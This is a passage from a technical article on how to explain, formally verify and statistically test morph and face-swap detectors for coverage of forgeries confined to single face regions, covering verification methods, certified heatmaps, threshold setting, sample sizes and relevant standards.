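In the second row, every region is relevant and the detector uses all of them, but it misses every forgery confined to one region. Only the third detector, for which all three regions are necessary, can have region coverage. Its coverage still depends on whether it recognizes actual forged mouths as forged.

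A domain that contains every possible arrangement of pixels includes all realistic forgeries, so a proof that no mouth in it can raise an alarm applies to them too. But finding a mouth in that domain that does raise an alarm means little, because it may be one that no camera or forger would produce. Marques-Silva acknowledges the problem of unrealistic inputs and describes a proposed solution, which is to infer constraints on the inputs and compute explanations only for images that satisfy them. For a forgery detector, those constraints would have to be loose enough to include the forgeries.

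### How programs find sufficient explanations

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. It starts with every feature fixed, which is always sufficient, and then tries to free the features one at a time. After freeing a feature, it uses a verification program to check whether any image in the domain now gets a different label. If none does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the procedure fixes it again.

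With the detector that ignores the mouth, the procedure might free the mouth first and find no image with a different label. When it then frees the nose, the verifier finds a forged nose that the detector flags, so the nose has to stay fixed. The same happens with the eyes, so the resulting explanation is the eyes and nose.

The procedure can't test the features separately and then free all those that passed. With the detector that requires two forged regions, freeing either the mouth or the nose alone is safe, but freeing both allows an alarm. The order of testing can also change the explanation. For that detector, starting with the mouth leaves the eyes and nose as the explanation, while starting with the eyes leaves the nose and mouth.

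The standard procedure queries the verifier once per feature, and each query is hard to solve. For networks with ReLU activations, an exact answer is possible, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave similarly. For each output, the smaller network returns a range that contains the original network's output, so an explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network can't be used to determine whether an explanation is sufficient, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The table gives average times per image and the share of explanations from two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, that were sufficient.

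| Images | Standard procedure | With merged neurons | Anchors, share sufficient | SIS, share sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 208 s | 122 s | 25% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 3% | 0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 17% | 6% |

Explaining each traffic sign image took almost three hours, even with the faster method. Anchors took about a second or less, but most of its explanations did not guarantee the label. It relies on sampling, which can easily miss the one combination of pixels that changes the label.

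### Faster proofs from bounds

Much of the recent progress comes from verifiers that compute lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the whole domain instead of exact answers. If the upper bound on the attack score is below the threshold, no image in the domain can raise an alarm. If it is above the threshold, the result is inconclusive, because the true maximum may still be below the threshold.

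Loose bounds can make a simple fact impossible to prove. Suppose a detector's score is −0.5 + a − b, where neurons a and b both equal 2m for a mouth value m between 0 and 1. The score is always −0.5. A program that tracks only the ranges of a and b, each from 0 to 2, gets a score range from −2.5 to 1.5 and can't rule out an alarm. If the program instead expresses both neurons as linear functions of m, they cancel, leaving −0.5. Linear bounds of this kind are much tighter, but they still become looser in deep networks and over large domains.

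*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to free many pixels at once. The bounds limit how much each feature could contribute towards a different label. Suppose the attack score is at least 1.0 below the threshold when every region is fixed, and freeing the mouth can raise it by at most 0.1, the nose by at most 0.6 and the eyes by at most 0.9. Freeing the mouth and nose together raises the score by at most 0.7, so the label cannot change. Freeing the eyes as well would raise that limit to 1.6, so the bounds would no longer guarantee the label. With only two labels, freeing the features with the smallest contributions first gives the largest possible set under these bounds. FAME then calculates new bounds for a narrower domain and looks for more features to free.

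FAME took 7.4 seconds per image on a small traffic-sign network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 20 neurons. An earlier method with an exact verifier took 185 seconds and gave slightly larger explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, while FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

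A single round of bounds on that larger network freed only about 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 on average. The exact figure is uncertain because the article gives 241 for the full procedure, which adds a step that should only be able to free more pixels.

Detectors of forged faces work on considerably larger images. Wang and Deng's face-swap detector, for example, used images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. A developer who cares about four face regions could ask four questions, one per region, instead of one per pixel. But each question would let thousands of pixels change by large amounts at once, which is when bounds are least precise.

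The experiments with FAME allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05 for the digits, 0.01 for the traffic signs and 2/255 (about 0.008) for CIFAR-10. A forged mouth would usually change many pixels by more than that, so it would fall outside the domain. If FAME freed all the mouth pixels in a passport photograph, it would prove that faint noise in the mouth can't change the label, which is desirable, but not that the detector ignores forged mouths.

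Boumazouza and colleagues regard a smaller sufficient explanation as strictly better than a larger one. That makes sense when the domain consists of small disturbances that a classifier should tolerate. The preference should be reversed when the verdict is "genuine" and the domain consists of real forgeries. If a detector has region coverage, every sufficient explanation must include every relevant region, so a short explanation would reveal a serious weakness.

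Long explanations, however, are hard for people to use. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) studied networks that explain a label by showing similar parts of training images. On almost every dataset, the ten best matches usually did not guarantee the label, so another image could have the same explanation and a different label. Explanations that did guarantee the label contained about six elements for handwritten digits, but more than 10,000 on average for bird species and 671 for correctly classified birds. A forgery detector that explained its labels by showing similar mouths and eyes could have the same problem.

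### Causal explanations and multiple sufficient regions

Other methods don't need the detector's weights because they only run it on altered images. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines a causal explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label when all the other pixels are set to a fixed value, such as black. Kelly and Chockler's program took about six seconds per image with ResNet50, a standard network far larger than those in the FAME experiments.

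They prove that causal explanations are equivalent to sufficient explanations if the label has to survive every possible replacement of the pixels outside the explanation. Their program approximates explanations using partly masked versions of the image, so it does not guarantee that the label would survive every replacement. In one example, a few pixels of a photograph were enough for the network to give the label "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt, even though the network labelled the complete photograph "ladybug".

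Kelly and Chockler write that logic-based explanations can be computed effectively only for monotonic or linear models and are therefore unsuitable for image classifiers. Results from Bassan and colleagues and from Boumazouza and colleagues show that this claim is too strong for small networks, but it still seems fair for networks the size of ResNet50.

Masking is a particular problem for "genuine" verdicts. A completely black picture contains no forged face, so a detector might well label it "genuine". Kelly and Chockler note that the minimal causal explanation is the empty set whenever a classifier gives the masked picture the same label as the original. Every photograph that such a detector labelled "genuine" would therefore have an empty explanation, which would not show which regions the detector checked.

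For "attack" verdicts, masking can at least show that several regions each contain enough evidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and searched for small groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest of the image was blurred or blacked out. They found such a group of ten or fewer patches in 80% of the photographs. Many photographs had more than one group, sometimes with no patches in common, and a single heatmap would not have shown the alternatives.

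In Kelly and Chockler's 2025 experiments, about 4% of the image was enough, on average, to keep the label. Sets of pixels that also reproduced the original confidence, and whose removal changed the label, covered about 53%. Evidently, many pixels can influence the confidence without being needed for the label.

If the eyes and the mouth of a complete morph are each sufficient in Shitole and colleagues' sense, the detector can recognize the morph from either one when the other is hidden. Like the two-region detector trained with erased regions, it may still miss a forged mouth next to genuine eyes.

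### What certified explanations certify

In verified perturbation analysis, which includes the bounds used by FAME, the certificate bounds the network's outputs for every image in a stated domain. It can guarantee that the label stays the same throughout that domain. It can guarantee an alarm for forged regions only if the domain consists of forgeries and the property to be proved is the label "attack". Boumazouza and colleagues write that earlier hybrids of formal and statistical methods, such as EVA, often lose the mathematical properties of a formal explanation.

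A certified heatmap guarantees something different. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify whether a pixel stays among the highest-scoring pixels of a heatmap when the image changes slightly. Their method works as follows:

1. It makes 100 copies of the image with random noise and computes a heatmap for each.
2. In every heatmap, it marks the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
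3. It certifies a pixel if a statistical test shows that the pixel gets the same mark with a probability above 75%. Otherwise it gives no answer for that pixel.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. A theorem then guarantees that the certified marks of the smoothed heatmap remain the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.10

Here Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.674 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 75% of the time. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

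This radius is tiny compared with a forgery. If colour values range from 0 to 1, changing all three values by 0.1 in every pixel of a 50-by-50-pixel mouth produces a change of size √7,500 × 0.1 ≈ 8.7, about 87 times the radius. The certificate therefore does not show how the heatmap, let alone the verdict, would change if someone forged the mouth.

A stable heatmap may also be wrong. Anani and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a square and checked whether the certified pixels were in the photograph that matched the chosen class. When they applied two gradient methods to the network's final layer, a large share of the pixels received certificates, but the maps located the right photograph no better than chance. LRP and a masking method called RISE gave the best overall balance of stability and accuracy. But if LRP's misleading map of the comparing neuron were stable,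 the certification method would still certify the intact eye as important.

### Which forgeries can a verifier handle?

To prove coverage directly, the verifier must check that the detector labels every image in the set M_r(x) "attack". The set can't contain every possible change to the mouth, because it would then include the unchanged photograph and other genuine mouths. A good detector should label those images "genuine", so it would fail the check.

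A verifier can handle a set of images such as a small neighbourhood around a known forgery. The developer starts with a photograph whose mouth is forged and asks an ordinary robustness question, whether the label stays "attack" when each pixel changes by up to, say, 0.01. A proof covers faint noise on that forgery but not a different forged mouth.

A blend between two fixed images is another set with a simple description. If a is the genuine photograph and b is an aligned picture of another face, the pixels in the mouth region are

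(1 − t) × a + t × b

and all other pixels stay as they are in a. The blending strength t is the only quantity that varies. The class needs a minimum strength, because the image is still genuine at t = 0. With a minimum of 0.3, the claim is that the detector raises an alarm for every t from 0.3 to 1.

For a network built from linear layers and ReLU activations, the score along such a blend consists of straight segments, so a verifier can check the claim exactly by finding every point where the segments meet. Suppose the score falls linearly from 0.2 at t = 0.3 to −0.1 at t = 0.6, then rises linearly to 0.8 at t = 1. Tests at strengths of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 would all raise alarms, but the verifier would find that the detector misses every blend between 0.5 and about 0.64.

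This calculation is much easier than letting every pixel in the mouth vary, because only one number changes. But the proof applies only to one pair of images. A developer could repeat it for thousands of pairs and still have no proof for the next applicant's photograph. Marques-Silva cites work showing that robustness can be decided for individual inputs but not globally, so developers can validate it only on a predetermined set of cases. Estimating how often the claim holds for new photographs requires statistical testing by region.

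Realistic forgeries are harder to describe. Morphing software moves pixels to align the two faces, in addition to mixing their values, and a forger may retouch the result. Compression rounds numbers in steps, while printing and scanning add effects that vary with the equipment. A developer can add some of these operations as layers in front of the detector, but each one loosens the bounds and requires more assumptions about what the forger did.

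For forgeries from an image generator, the developer could connect the generator to the detector and let the verifier vary the generator's input. This would define the set precisely without a formula for realistic faces. However, the verifier would have to analyse both networks together, and current generators are far larger than the networks for which FAME produced explanations. The proof would also cover only that generator, with the settings and input range the developer chose.

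The design of the detector can make some proofs easier. The 2018 morph detectors never received the forehead, so no verifier is needed to prove that they can't respond to a forgery there. Proving that a detector does respond to forged mouths is easier if a separate network receives only the mouth and its alarm is enough to label the whole photograph "attack". The verifier then has to analyse only that network. If it proves that the network flags every mouth in a set of forgeries, the detector will flag any photograph with one of those mouths, whatever the rest of the face looks like.

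## How can region coverage be tested before a detector is used?

A developer can test region coverage by forging one region at a time in many genuine photographs and counting how many forgeries the detector misses. This requires only the detector's scores, not its weights. BioLab, the University of Bologna's biometrics laboratory, also uses only scores in its public morph benchmark, where each program receives a face image and returns a morph score. Such counts are the best evidence available for detectors too large for formal proofs.

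### Name the regions and forgeries first

The tester should write down the claim before making any test images. It might read: "At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of genuine passport photographs, the detector misses at most 5% of forgeries in the left eye, right eye, nose or mouth, made with any of three named programs and submitted as files or as scanned prints." The claim doesn't cover any region or program it doesn't name.

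Even the choice between testing on files and testing on prints can greatly change a detector's error rate. *Empowering Morphing Attack Detection using Interpretable Image-Text Foundation Model* (Patwardhan, Ramachandra and Venkatesh, 2025) reports results for a detector based on CLIP at thresholds where it missed 10% of morphs. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of genuine photographs submitted as files, 43% of good scanned prints and 91% of poor ones.

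Testing a long list of conditions requires many images. Four regions, three programs and two ways of submitting the picture make 24 combinations, or 7,200 forged images at 300 per combination.

### Matched images and controls

The test needs an untouched version of each photograph and one version for each region, with only that region forged. Different people or lighting then can't explain a difference between the results for eyes and mouths. Every version should go through the same cropping, resizing and compression, and nobody in the test should appear in the training data.

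Inserting a forged region can leave its own traces, such as a softened edge, so the test also needs a control in which a genuine region from another picture of the same person is inserted in the same way. The benchmark by Reddy and Das lacks this control. If the forging program redraws the whole picture, the test also needs genuine photographs that the program has redrawn without an edit.

A control should contain only the traces that come from building the test. The blended skin texture inside a morphed mouth is part of the forgery, so it doesn't belong in the control.

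The table shows made-up results for 300 photographs.

| Region | Forgeries flagged | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 288 (96%) | 6 (2%) |
| Right eye | 285 (95%) | 9 (3%) |
| Nose | 279 (93%) | 12 (4%) |
| Mouth | 270 (90%) | 255 (85%) |

The detector flags 90% of forged mouths, but it flags genuine mouths inserted into an image almost as often. The edge left by insertion probably triggers most of these alarms, so the detector might miss a forged mouth without that edge.

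Controls have exposed a similar problem in real tests. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) printed and scanned both morphs and genuine photographs. Most detectors missed few of the scanned morphs but also flagged most of the genuine scans as morphs. Without the genuine scans, the detectors would have seemed to work well on printed pictures.

### One threshold for every region

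The tester should set the threshold on genuine photographs like those the detector will receive, before looking at any results for forgeries. In the 2020 tests, one detector caught 96% of a set of morphs at its developer's threshold. It also flagged 98% of the photographs used to make those morphs and 71% of police mugshots, but practically no visa photographs. When Ngan and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 1% of the mugshots, the detector missed practically all the morphs.

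Setting a strict threshold requires many genuine photographs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the current version of that evaluation, uses a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. A thousand genuine photographs would produce about three false alarms at that rate, too few to set the threshold reliably. Ten thousand would produce about 30, which still leaves the rate uncertain by roughly a third in either direction.

The same threshold must then apply to every region, because an operator doesn't know where a forgery might be. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) reports EERs, with a new threshold for each combination of detector, morphing program and printing condition. This is reasonable for comparing how well the scores separate genuine photographs from forged ones, but EERs for each region would make detection in a weak region look better than it is in use. Suppose genuine photographs have scores with a mean of 0 and a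 standard deviation of 1, forged eyes raise the mean to 3, and forged mouths raise it to 1.

| Forged region | EER | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 7% | 75% |
| Mouth | 31% | 9% |

The detector catches fewer than one in ten forged mouths at the threshold in use, although its equal error rate (EER) of 31% means that it catches about two thirds of them at a different threshold.

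Jin and colleagues also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold where a detector misses 1% of morphs. The same calculation for a detector's worst region would show what share of genuine photographs it would wrongly flag if it were set to catch most forgeries there. In the example, catching 95% of forged mouths would mean flagging 74% of genuine photographs.

An average can hide a failure in one category. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) tests prompts that ask an AI model whether a photograph is a morph. With one prompt, the model missed 19% of morphs overall. It caught all 40 morphs from each of two generative methods but missed 23 of the 40 made by the older technique of aligning and blending facial landmarks. A report on regions should similarly give the miss rate for each region and name the worst one.

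An agency could set a maximum error rate for each image region, as a certification scheme for biometric sensors has done for each type of attack. A January 2018 revision recorded in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2018) required error rates below 20% for most attack types and below 50% for every type tested.

### How many images does the test need?

Even a detector that misses nothing in the test may miss forgeries later. If its true miss rate is p, it catches n independent forgeries in a row with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

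(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a detector misses none of 300 forged mouths, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. If it misses none of 40, as with the two generative methods above, the bound is about 7%. Testers call this the rule of three, and the change log of FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records a table for applying it to false acceptances.

A tester who wants a separate bound for each of four regions, with 95% confidence that all four hold, has to divide the 5% risk among them. Each bound then has a 1.25% risk of being wrong. Since −ln(0.0125) ≈ 4.4, each bound becomes 4.4/n, or about 1.5% for 300 images per region.

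A single claim about the worst region doesn't need this correction. The tester can calculate the four ordinary 95% bounds and report the largest. That figure can be too low only if the bound for the truly worst region is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The next table gives the upper bounds when a detector misses some of the 300 forgeries in a region.

| Misses in 300 | Bound for one region | Bound for each of four regions |
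|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Results near the top of the table would be far better than any in the 2018 morph experiment, where the best network missed 21% of mouth-only morphs. At that rate, a test with 300 images would have 63 misses and an upper bound of about 25% on the miss rate.

### Why thousands of images may count as a few hundred

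The formula holds only for independent trials, and images of the same person aren't independent. If the detector misses a forged mouth in one video frame because the light is poor, it will probably miss it in the next frame too.

The RLDF test set contains about 286,000 forged images, but they come from only 140 pairs of videos. Mouths swapped by one program account for 4,480 of these images, 32 frames from each pair. If the detector missed none of them and every frame were independent, the formula would give a bound of 0.07%. It is safer to count a pair as a failure if the detector misses any of its frames. With no failures in 140 pairs, the bound is 2.1%, about 30 times higher.

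Reusing photographs in different morphs causes the same difficulty. One dataset in the 2020 NIST tests had 11,966 morphs made from 233 source photographs, so each photograph was used in about 100 morphs on average. Those photographs could make at most 116 two-person morphs without reusing any. If a detector missed none of 116 independent morphs, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 2.6%, compared with 0.03% if all 11,966 were independent.

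Commercial tests can have even fewer people. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) lists a test of defences against masks and similar attacks that uses 750 attempts but only ten people and five attack types. If the tester counted people instead of attempts, a perfect result would give an upper bound of 26% on the error rate.

Asking the detector about the same picture several times doesn't add independent trials either. In the prompt experiment, the miss rate fell from 23% with one response to 19% when an alarm in any of three responses counted as a detection. The tester should use as many responses per picture as the operator will, and count each picture as one trial.

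Forgeries from one program also share traces, so testing more of them reveals little about how well a detector catches forgeries from other programs. If the prompt experiment had used only the two generative methods, it would have found no misses in 80 morphs, giving an upper bound of 3.7% on the miss rate. That bound would not apply to landmark-based morphs, which had a miss rate of 58%, because it covers only the kinds of forgery in the sample.

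Adding programs to the test helps, but slowly. If a detector passed with all eight RLDF programs, up to 31% of the programs forgers use could still defeat it, even if the eight were a random sample of those programs. The eight aren't a random sample, because researchers chose them from published tools.

### What official tests and rules require

NIST lists the share of morphs that each detector misses for each morph dataset. The datasets differ mainly in the morphing program and the quality of its output. Two datasets in the 2020 edition came from the same 254 photographs, with the whole picture blended in one and only the face in the other. NIST gives no separate results for eyes, noses or mouths.

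In their 2025 guidance, Ngan and Grother advise agencies to use such evaluations for a first estimate of the right threshold and then adjust it through tests in their own operations. They don't ask for results by region.

ISO/IEC 20059 (ISO, 2025) mainly covers the error rates of morph detectors and morphing attack potential, which measures how well a class of morphs deceives face recognition systems. Its table of contents lists no clause on face regions, and ISO warns in the introduction that evaluating a system's resistance to morphs is not a security evaluation.

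A related standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only attacks at the capture device, such as a mask held up to a camera (ISO, 2023). It therefore doesn't cover a morph uploaded with a passport application. According to *ISO/IEC 30107 Series*, an unofficial guide, testers must report the miss rate separately for each attack type. A morph tester could apply the same rule and treat "mouth only" as a separate type.

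The EU's AI Act has broader duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 13 requires instructions that state the accuracy the provider tested for. However, the Act's list of high-risk border-control systems excludes the verification of travel documents, so a passport morph detector may fall outside these duties.

An agency that wants results by region should therefore ask for them in its contract with the supplier.

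### A trial run without consequences

In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported on a talk by Mei Ngan of NIST. She said a leading differential detector would catch about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine images. She suggested that agencies could run detectors in the background and investigate flagged cases afterwards.

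Such a trial would measure false alarms under real conditions, but investigating only flagged photographs wouldn't find the morphs the detector missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged photographs wouldn't help much if morphs are rare. An agency could instead add test forgeries, each confined to one region, to a copy of the incoming photographs so that none enter real applications, then count how many the detector flags.

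### What can heatmaps add?

Heatmaps can suggest which regions to test. If the maps for many morphs are bright along the hairline, the tester can add the hairline to the list. If they are bright in an empty corner of the background, the detector may be using a trace left by software, and redrawn genuine photographs would be a good control. Comparing the maps for a forged mouth and an inserted genuine one may help a developer see why the detector flags both. Detection rates have to confirm whatever the maps suggest.

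After an alarm, a heatmap might help an inspector decide where to look first. For a single suspect photograph, Ngan and Grother recommend first looking for visible flaws, for example around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows. The inspector then checks the file's metadata and, for a renewal, compares the picture with the applicant's earlier photographs. If doubts remain, the agency can reject the application and ask for a new photograph from a trusted source. A heatmap can speed up only the search for visible flaws, and the other steps are useful even when the inspector sees nothing wrong with the picture.

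The map can also highlight the wrong part of the face, as the region-naming network's maps did when they marked the intact eye. An inspector who finds nothing there might dismiss a correct alarm. Agencies should therefore use a mapping method that has located known partial forgeries with the same detector, and still tell inspectors to examine the whole face.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that heatmaps are noisy and imprecise, and that border staff without technical training may find them hard to interpret. This is plausible, but their experiments measure detection accuracy, not how well people understand explanations. They propose text explanations instead. Their detector compares the photograph with one sentence describing a genuine face and one describing a morph, and selects the better match. The selected sentence may be easier to read than a heatmap, but it doesn't show the inspector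 where to look in this photograph, because the developer wrote it in advance.

An agency can test whether maps help inspectors by showing them the same photographs under three randomly assigned conditions: alone, with the detector's label, and with both the label and the map. Without the label-only condition, the agency might credit the map with an improvement that came from the label. The test should include false alarms, missed forgeries and maps that highlight the wrong region, because a map that makes inspectors trust every alarm would look helpful if every alarm in the test were correct.

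Explanation maps are more dangerous when the verdict is "genuine". A map that highlights the eyes, nose and mouth can look like evidence that the detector checked all three, even though it might have given the same verdict if the mouth had been forged. It would be safer to leave the map out of these verdicts and give the officer the test result for the region where the detector performed worst, such as "missed 63 of 300 forged mouths".
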